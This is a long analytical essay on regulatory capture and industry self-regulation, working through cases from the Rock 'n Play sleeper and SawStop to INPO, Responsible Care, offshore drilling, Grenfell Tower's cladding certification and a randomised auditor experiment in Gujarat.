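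Fisher-Price's best argument, reported in Good Morning America's *Fisher-Price ignored warnings on Rock 'n Play sleepers* (2021), is that in 2017 the CPSC itself proposed turning the 30-degree standard into law. The House report blames the CPSC's weak powers, which is fair for recalls and public warnings but less convincing for the standard itself. The 2008 act let the CPSC go beyond the voluntary standard, and in 2010 it had a written 5-degree limit that it chose not to apply to inclined sleepers.

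### Whether the sleeper standard was capture

A rule that served the public in 2010 would at least have barred the sale of inclined products for overnight sleep until someone had shown they were safe. Canada took a similar position in 2011, so regulators didn't need hindsight to reach it. Fisher-Price lobbied against the 5-degree limit in the Commission's draft, and its engineer led the committee that wrote the replacement, an ASTM standard with a 30-degree limit.

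The Commission might well have left hammocks out of the bassinet rule without any pressure from Fisher-Price, which would explain part of that change. ASTM had agreed to write a separate hammock standard in November 2009, before Fisher-Price's letter. Commissioner Nancy Nord was already worried about banning hammocks when the commissioners voted to publish the proposal in March 2010 (Nord, 2010, *Statement of Commissioner Nancy Nord on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*). The hammock makers were mostly small firms that the rule might have put out of business.

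None of this explains the 30-degree limit, which a committee could have set lower in a separate standard. The limit's match with the company's product, the missing rationale and the chairman's employer make weakening capture the most likely explanation. The evidence of intent is weaker, because Fisher-Price's staff may have believed their product was safe. The capture may also have been strong in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because without the standard Dorel would have had no committee to cite and Fisher-Price would have had one less argument to offer worried doctors.

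### Table saws: a standard that left out the remedy

Table saw manufacturers used a voluntary standard to resist a stricter rule. Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, invented a saw that carries a small electrical signal on its blade. Skin changes the signal, which triggers a brake that stops the blade in about five milliseconds. A hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 1.5 millimetres in that time, so the user gets a nick instead of losing a finger. Gass offered the invention to the big manufacturers, failed to reach a licensing deal, and founded his own company, SawStop. In 2003 he and his partners petitioned the CPSC to require saws to limit how deeply the blade can cut a user.

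The Commission estimated that blade contact sent about 30,000 people to American emergency rooms in 2015, and that more than 4,000 of them had an amputation. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' association, answered that its members already followed a voluntary standard, which had been revised in 2007 to add better blade guards and a plate behind the blade that stops the wood from pinching it. The Commission found no clear drop in injuries between 2004 and 2015, which casts doubt on the claim that the standard adequately reduced the risk.

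The manufacturers also objected that a mandatory rule would give SawStop a monopoly, because it held the main patents. This was a serious objection, since SawStop had sued Bosch for selling a saw with a different blade-stopping system and got imports of that saw into the United States blocked. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up one key patent if a federal rule took effect, though it held many others. The Commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised one in 2023, but at the end of 2024, more than 21 years after the petition, it had adopted neither.

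The case for a stricter rule looks good on the capture test, since the Commission expected its benefits to be much larger than its costs. The manufacturers' opposition is documented, but it is much harder to show that it stopped the rule. The patents, the higher price of the saws and changes in the Commission's political majority could each explain the delay. SawStop also had a commercial interest, and a rule that only its products could easily meet might have become an entry barrier, as with Yandle's bootleggers. The Commission's proposal limited the depth of the cut without naming a technology, but a performance requirement does little for competition if one company owns the practical ways of meeting it.

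## Nuclear power, chemicals and offshore drilling: three industries that policed themselves

The committees in the earlier cases wrote standards and left inspectors, agencies and courts to enforce them. Under self-regulation, an industry both sets and enforces its own rules, with or without a public authority behind it. In the United States, self-regulation ranges from informal codes to self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA, which supervises securities brokers. There is now a plan for an industry-run body for AI.

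Companies that run nuclear plants, make chemicals and drill for oil offshore have all tried some form of self-regulation. In each industry, one bad accident could damage every company's reputation.

### Nuclear plants: grades read out behind closed doors

In 1979 part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. Two months later, in December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives.

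*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team had about 20 members. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing and reviewing their report. They also watched the plant's staff do simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

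INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year its president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, and a former nuclear executive compared the recognition to winning an Academy Award.

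Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the plant owners' mutual insurer, could also see the grades and charged top-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever left. This largely solved the free-rider problem, because a utility could not save its fees and still benefit from public confidence in other plants.

INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor.

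INPO kept its reports confidential, but it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety failures at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan, and in 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

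The National Commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO earned its authority. But peer pressure failed there until a public regulator closed the plant, and management changed more than three years after the first reports.

### No plants to compare with

By 2010 American nuclear plants ran more efficiently than in the 1980s and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. The rate of collective radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

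These trends can't show how much INPO contributed. Every utility belonged to it, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare. The NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and operators were gaining experience. Utilities also had a commercial reason to avoid emergency shutdowns, since a plant sells no electricity while it is shut down.

The grades are also confidential, so researchers cannot check whether sites graded 3 or 4 went on to have more trouble than sites graded 1. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial. Peach Bottom is better evidence for INPO than the trends are, because complaints from INPO's inspectors prompted the regulator to act.

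### Responsible Care: a code with no inspectors

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls showed that most people, except those living near a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Canadian industry started the Responsible Care programme in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

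Responsible Care began with six codes covering over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

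An outside group tested the promise that members would be open about their policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, but the reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

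### What happened to members' emissions

Most chemical companies never joined the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

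Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members in 1990. From then until 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The gap is small, but it is in the wrong direction for a programme meant to reduce pollution.

King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant. This estimate depends only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few, since membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. They cautiously concluded that members had not improved faster than other firms.

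Chemical plants as a whole cut their toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn activists' attention to the companies outside it, in which case the programme helped to reduce pollution mostly at plants that had not signed up.

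The poor scores of early members look like adverse selection, a problem familiar to insurers. If everyone pays the same premium, the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy. Every member of Responsible Care got the same badge, which was most useful to companies with a poor record to hide. As more of these companies join, the badge becomes a weaker sign of good performance, so companies with good records have less reason to want it. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which a company makes less effort after joining because the badge protects it from criticism.

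The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first appears. Most of the 1990 members already belonged to a trade association when it imposed the programme on them, so they had not chosen it to hide their pollution. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They also had worse scores than outsiders, but the relationship was only about half as strong.

### Whether joining made plants dirtier

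If dirty firms are more likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members doesn't show what joining does to them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. A draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Because Dow has to do the work anyway, promising to reduce pollution costs it less, and it becomes more likely to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If plants like that pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause.

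The data covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline.

The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana in some way other than through membership. Dow might move its dirtiest production there, for example, which would make membership look worse than it was. The result also depended on the researchers' choices. In the draft, which used a smaller sample, membership had no significant effect on average, though a few versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to plant size. It seems fairly safe to say that Responsible Care did not reduce its members' pollution before 2002, but the evidence that it increased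 their pollution is weaker.

The programme may have done better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

### A better result on accidents

The same two researchers got a more favourable result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. However, they reported in a slide presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, that members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12.

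To measure the effect of membership, they again needed a reason for joining that did not directly affect accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law already required firms to cut. The pollution code required little extra of a firm with a high share, and the filters and incinerators it had to install for air pollution should not affect how often its workers fall or its tanks explode.

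By this method, membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. The estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest conventional threshold, and the effect on fatal accidents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The estimate also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That seems high, even though large firms were more likely to join and their plants may well have been more dangerous. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared members' plants with outside plants that had similar recorded characteristics, and found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. On that estimate, members' plants would have had about 2.25 without the programme, twice the rate at other plants, which is more plausible.

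Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what firms spend and save by reducing each. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and firms can prevent many of them through closer management, since workers already want to be safe. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the federal database were unregulated, so a firm gained little by reducing them. Self-regulation therefore seems to have worked where members had their own reasons to improve.

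### Adding outside checks

By 2002 the association was changing the programme. Yosie, a defender of Responsible Care, answered the criticism in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. The association also decided that year to require outside certification, which became compulsory in 2005 and which members had to renew every three years.

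Li and colleagues tested whether certification reduced accidents, using data from 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. They measured how members' accident rates changed after 2005 and subtracted the change at non-members' plants over the same years. They found that neither certification nor membership itself significantly reduced accidents in this later period. Perhaps the benefit came early and other companies then caught up, or federal rules on chemical accidents, which tightened in 1992, made the programme less important.

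They do cite a study in which members cut pollution more than non-members did after certification began. That fits the earlier results, because members had the most reason to do less than they promised on pollution. Certifiers can also have conflicts of interest if they depend on fees from the companies they check.

### Offshore drilling: safety standards from a lobbyist

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, had long relied on standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is also the oil industry's main lobbyist in the United States.

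In 1993 API published Recommended Practice 75, which describes a safety and environmental management system. Under such a system, a company works out the hazards of an operation, decides how to control them, and checks that the controls work. The practice was voluntary. In the early 2000s MMS tried to make every operator show that it had a complete system, and API resisted for years. Britain had adopted a similar requirement, known as the safety case, in the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Many of the companies drilling in the Gulf already worked this way in the North Sea.

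From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The National Commission took this as evidence that regulation and company culture explained the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of management systems, since Europe's regulators and working practices differed in other ways too. But lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the companies had the same knowledge in both places.

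Industry officials told the National Commission that API's safety standards had drifted from best practice to the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. This is likely when a standard needs broad agreement from the companies that must pay to meet it. The government copied API's standards, including their weaknesses. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well, or for the negative-pressure test, which checks whether oil and gas can leak in. The cement that Halliburton prepared for the Macondo well had repeatedly failed tests in the company's own laboratory.

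The Interior Department announced a mandatory rule in September 2010, five months after the explosion. The rule made Recommended Practice 75 binding by incorporating it by reference, so the text of the new law came from the organisation that had fought the requirement. The National Commission called the practice a reasonable starting point that needed immediate updating.

It also recommended that the industry create a safety institute like INPO, with its own inspectors and separate from API, which it called "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, API objected that one accident should not discredit a whole industry and said it was already developing a safety programme for deepwater drilling. The industry opened its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 as part of API.

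### The capture test offshore

The rule that would have served the public is fairly clear, because MMS had proposed it and Britain already had it. It is also well documented that API opposed mandatory management systems for most of a decade, and that it opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped regulators identify risks. API's opposition was repeated and deliberate, as Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires. Management systems stayed voluntary until after the disaster.

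MMS's weakness could also explain the delay. The agency could not match industry salaries and had too few experts to write or defend complicated rules, so it might have moved slowly even without opposition. The Gulf had also gone three decades without a major spill, which made the rule seem less urgent. Both probably account for part of the delay, but API was exploiting the agency's weakness, and the agency's own attempts to bring in the rule suggest that indifference was not the main obstacle. This one rule was therefore probably a case of weakening capture.

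There is much less evidence that API was responsible for the missing rules on cement and pressure tests. The National Commission describes these gaps in the regulations but no proposal to fill them that API blocked. MMS may simply have left the rules out.

It is also unclear whether the management rule would have prevented the explosion. In its 2009 sustainability report, BP already claimed to have consistent management processes and rigorous risk management. Its earlier disasters, including a 2005 refinery explosion in Texas City that killed 15 people, had happened despite similar promises. Requiring BP to write down its system would have helped only if someone had then checked how the rig actually worked.

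### What separated the three programmes

| | Nuclear: INPO | Chemicals: Responsible Care before 2005 | Offshore oil: API's practice before 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checked companies** | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | The company itself, with peer reviews from 1996 | The company itself, if it chose to |
| **Cost of doing badly** | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Pressure from peers; no expulsions in the first decade | None from API |
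| **Public regulator** | Could close the plant | Enforced the law, but not the codes | Relied on API's standards |
| **Lobbying** | Separate from INPO | Same association | Same association |
| **Measured result** | Better performance, but no comparison group | No cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents early on | No study of the practice; deaths over four times Europe's rate |

In all three industries, one company's accident hurt all the others. This shared fate better explains why industries start these programmes than whether the programmes work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to free-ride on the others' precautions.

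An industry can also protect a shared reputation through publicity. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who lose their own catch if they overfish. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly when the public blames the company, so its trade association can help by changing what people think.

Nuclear companies could act on their shared fate more easily than oil companies because 26 executives could meet in one room. The oil industry has many more companies, from global giants to small independents, and they use varied technology that they may not want rivals' engineers to see. But Rees found that nuclear utilities were also fragmented before Three Mile Island, each behaving like an "island unto itself", so a bad enough accident can apparently overcome fragmentation.

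An industry can arrange inspections more easily than sanctions. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another, as the boiler and conduit cases suggest, and oil executives wanted assurances about antitrust before they would cooperate on safety. The nuclear industry avoided much of this problem because its insurer set the premiums and the NRC ordered the shutdowns. The government could have created a similar sanction offshore. It controls the seabed on the public's behalf, and the National Commission noted that it could require companies to join a safety institute before drilling there.

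Two other American programmes show what can happen when no regulator backs them. Electric utilities that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash followed a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The same year the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, ended a voluntary programme that had let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

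Andrew King reached a similar view from the chemical studies. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes depend on an outside threat from regulators or campaigners and on clear, impartial checks. Three programmes can't show which condition matters most, because INPO had all of them at once. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival, an advantage the other programmes lacked.

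Separation from lobbying has the least support as a general condition for effective self-regulation, because Responsible Care belonged to a lobbying association and may still have prevented accidents. Chemical companies saved money when they prevented accidents. API, however, was asked to set standards that would cost its members money, while those members were paying it to keep such costs down.

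## Grenfell Tower: testers and certifiers paid by the manufacturers

British makers of building products chose and paid the laboratories and certifiers that vouched for how their products behaved in a fire, as chemical companies did with their certifiers under Responsible Care. In June 2017 a fridge caught fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 1970s block of flats in west London. The flames reached cladding added to the outside in a recent refurbishment and climbed the walls. The BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* reports that many residents were trapped on the upper floors.

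The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire finished in September 2024. Its volume on the manufacturers, *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), identifies the cladding panels as the main reason the fire spread so fast. Each panel had a 3-millimetre sheet of polyethylene, the plastic used in carrier bags, between two half-millimetre sheets of aluminium.

### What the rules asked of a tall building's walls

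The Building Regulations for England and Wales required external walls to adequately resist the spread of fire. The government's guidance, Approved Document B, described ways to meet that requirement. Designers could depart from the guidance if they showed that the wall complied some other way.

For buildings over 18 metres tall, the guidance offered two main routes. Under the first, the designer chose each product by its own fire rating. The surface of the cladding had to reach British Class 0 or European Class B, and the insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", meaning that it hardly burned. Under the second, a laboratory tested the complete wall to a standard called BS 8414 by building a mock-up about eight metres high and lighting a fire at its base. A pass covered only the wall tested, so it no longer applied if the cladding or insulation changed.

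Class 0 and Class B come from reaction-to-fire tests, which measure how easily a product ignites, how far flames spread across it and how much heat it gives off. For Class 0, a laboratory puts small samples through two British tests. Class B is a European rating, on a scale from A1, the best, to F. The main European test exposes panels, mounted as they would be on a building, to a gas burner. The two systems measure different things, but Approved Document B listed Class 0 and Class B together in one diagram, which made them look equivalent.

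Class 0 was a poor measure for a metal-faced panel with a plastic core. In testing, the flame meets the aluminium face of a flat sample, but a panel on a building has cut edges and can buckle in the heat. In 1997 laboratory results put an earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE, in Class 0. It had the same thicknesses of aluminium and polyethylene as the Grenfell panels, with polyethylene making up three-quarters of the total. After the fire the government argued that the guidance had always excluded such cores, because they counted as "filler" that had to be of limited combustibility. Many in the industry had not read the guidance that way.

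Manufacturers paid for the tests and could keep the reports confidential. A manufacturer could also pay a certifier, such as the British Board of Agrément (BBA), to review its evidence and issue a certificate describing what the product could do. Certifiers usually relied on test reports the manufacturer supplied. Designers trusted the certificates, so manufacturers used them to sell their products.

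### The test Arconic kept to itself

Arconic made the Grenfell panels in France and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE. Specialist fabricators either left the panels flat, to be riveted to a frame, or folded the edges to make shallow trays, called cassettes, that hung on hidden rails. On 2 December 2004 the French national testing organisation for construction, CSTB, tested both versions for Arconic. The riveted panel reached Class B. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat, and the cassette got no rating.

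The inquiry explained why folding could make the panel more dangerous. Fabricators must cut grooves in the aluminium to bend it, which exposes more of the core. The folded trays can also hold molten plastic, and their skins come apart more easily because no rivets hold them.

Claude Wehrle, who handled fire certification at Arconic, later said his colleagues had treated the cassette result as a fluke, and they didn't repeat the test until 2011. The riveted result was also doubtful. In a 2016 email, Wehrle described "arranging" the system to pass, and the 2004 test had left a 50-millimetre air gap behind the panel when 20 millimetres was more realistic.

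Arconic needed a BBA certificate to sell to British housing projects, which its sales manager thought could make up half the UK market. The only British fire tests it cited in its 2006 and 2007 applications were on a fire-retardant version of the panel. On the application form, the BBA asked for all data from the previous three years, a period that included the failed cassette test. In May 2007 Hamo Gregorian, the BBA's project manager, asked for fire data on the standard plastic core. Wehrle sent him only the riveted result and called it "the fire reaction certificate for our product". Arconic's contract with the BBA required it to disclose all the test data it had. The inquiry concluded that Wehrle had deliberately and dishonestly misled the BBA.

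The BBA made this easier than it should have been. According to the French report, the rating applied only to riveted panels, but the BBA had agreed to certify the panel as a material, regardless of how builders would fix it. One of its managers told the inquiry that it was up to the client to decide what the BBA assessed. The BBA had also cut its price during the negotiations. Gregorian, who was not a fire specialist, accepted every piece of text that Wehrle proposed and relied on colleagues to check the part about fire. The BBA asked the Building Research Establishment (BRE), Britain's best-known fire laboratory, for advice about the back of the panel, then told it the advice was no longer necessary.

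In certificate 08/4510, issued on 14 January 2008, the BBA wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". The certificate covered riveted panels and cassettes without distinguishing between them. Nobody had ever run the Class 0 tests on Reynobond 55 PE.

### From the certificate to the tower

Arconic was warned about the fire risk at an industry event in Oslo in September 2007. A consultant there compared 5,000 square metres of polyethylene-core panels to a truck carrying 19,000 litres of oil, and asked what the supplier's responsibility would be if a building clad in them burned and killed 60 to 70 people. He may have been promoting solid aluminium, but Arconic's marketing manager took him seriously and suggested working out the cost of selling only the fire-retardant version. Arconic tried to make that version as cheap as the standard one, failed, and kept selling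 both.

In March 2010 Wehrle told colleagues to keep the cassette's failure to reach Class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". CSTB tested cassettes again in 2011 and had to stop that test early too. It gave them Class E after a much milder test with a single small flame. The BBA was reviewing its certificate at the time. Arconic had not sent it the 2004 cassette result, and on 24 June the BBA confirmed the certificate until 2014. Five days later CSTB told Arconic about the new failure, which Arconic did not report to the BBA either. A few days after that, in notes of a meeting with a competitor, Wehrle wrote that Arconic could "still work with national regulations who are not as restrictive". He noted that Spain no longer allowed cassettes with a plastic core.

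On 23 April 2014 Arconic's UK sales representative sent the BBA certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor for the refurbishment, to support the use of Reynobond on the tower. Harley passed it to the main contractor, Rydon, and the architects, Studio E. The BBA read the certificate as covering only three finishes, and the "Smoke Silver" used on the tower was not one of them. Another company then folded the panels into cassettes.

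An accurate certificate might not have kept the plastic-cored panels off the tower. If the BBA had seen the cassette result, it would probably have limited the certificate to riveted panels, and Harley could have riveted the same material to the building. The inquiry thought Reynobond 55 PE had little chance of reaching Class 0. This is hard to reconcile with the 1997 rating of a very similar panel, though the plastic and coatings were not identical. The weak guidance would still have been a problem even if Arconic had disclosed everything.

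### The insulation makers, the laboratory and the department

The insulation behind the panels was foam, mostly Celotex RS5000 with a small amount of Kingspan K15. Such foam burns too readily to be classed as having limited combustibility, so its makers relied on full-scale wall tests. Kingspan passed one in 2005 and for years sold K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general, although the result applied only to the wall tested.

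Celotex wanted a share of that market. Its first full-scale test, in early 2014, failed. In May, it tested a wall with fire-resistant boards next to the temperature sensors. The wall passed, and BRE's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry described Celotex's conduct as a "dishonest scheme", according to Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*.

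BRE had been a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997, and had since come to depend on income from customers. The inquiry criticised its poor supervision and record-keeping, and found that it had sometimes put accommodating customers ahead of rigour. Manufacturers could also put pressure on people they weren't paying. After the façade consultancy Wintech questioned the use of K15, Kingspan's technical manager wrote in an internal email, quoted by the trade magazine Building, that Kingspan would sue if Wintech wasn't careful.

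In 2001 the government department responsible for the Building Regulations paid BRE for a series of wall tests, in which a wall with polyethylene-core panels burned violently. Officials neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. In 2013 the coroner investigating a fire that killed six people at Lakanal House, another London tower block, recommended a review of Approved Document B. The department had not completed the review when Grenfell burned. The inquiry attributed part of the delay to the government's drive to cut regulation.

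Arconic's conduct is better documented than that of almost any company in the earlier cases, but it only partly fits the definition of capture. Arconic changed how a rule was applied, not its text, by getting a panel with no qualifying test treated as though it qualified. It did this mainly by deceiving the BBA, which is different from winning it over. The BBA's deference to a paying client is closer to weakening capture, though its lack of fire expertise and the confusing diagram explain some of its mistakes. The weak guidance seems to have resulted more from the department's inaction than from anything Arconic did.

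### The companies' answers and the government's reforms

Arconic argued that designers were responsible for checking that a product suited their building. It also said that CSTB had published its results. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry replied that designers could check only the information available to them, and that the European ratings had probably not appeared on CSTB's website before December 2014, months after Harley received the certificate. Wehrle refused to testify, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign proceedings. The findings about him therefore rest on his emails, his written statements and his colleagues' evidence, and they are not a criminal verdict.

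Kingspan told the inquiry that in tests after the fire, flames spread quickly over Reynobond panels even with non-combustible insulation behind them, according to Building. This is a good argument about what caused the deaths at Grenfell, but it doesn't excuse how Kingspan sold K15. Celotex said its marketing literature clearly stated the conditions under which RS5000 was acceptable. A customer who followed those conditions exactly would still not have known about the extra boards.

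In December 2018, the government had already banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. In February 2025, in its formal reply to the inquiry, it accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle. It removed Class 0 from the guidance the following month.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products, and wanted manufacturers to give it each product's full testing history. Ministers agreed to create the regulator but did not want it to test and certify products, because that would give it a conflict of interest of its own. In January 2026, as a step towards the single regulator, they moved the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees high-rise buildings, from the Health and Safety Executive into a new body. Under this plan, manufacturers will probably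 keep paying private laboratories, with closer public supervision.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Grenfell can't show how much it matters who pays the tester, because there is no comparable set of products that independent testers checked. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues made such a comparison with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

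Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

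The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the rest as they were. Under the new rules, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

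Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. They found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported 85 percent. So the auditors had falsely reported 29 of every 100 readings as compliant. They often chose numbers just under the limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73 percent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. If plants had been aiming to stay just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

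The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. These firms could measure pollution properly, so lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution directly. Among plants outside a separate experiment on inspections, average pollution was also lower under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. That fits how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened closure or cut off the power for readings slightly over a limit, but took one of those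 steps more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

The pollution result is less certain than the one on false reports. Part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers thought those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. They estimated benefits of about $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

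The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show that changing who pays would have been enough. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of a recheck could still invent the readings. Some evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy added to the effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the link was introduced, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

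### What carries over to other audits

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor, so the conflict of interest is common. They cautioned that their results might not hold for other industries or countries. They followed the plants for only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

Better auditing helped in Gujarat partly because the regulator acted on bad results. In Britain, the department had an accurate result on polyethylene-core panels in 2001 and did not act on it, so independent testers would have had little effect on the department.

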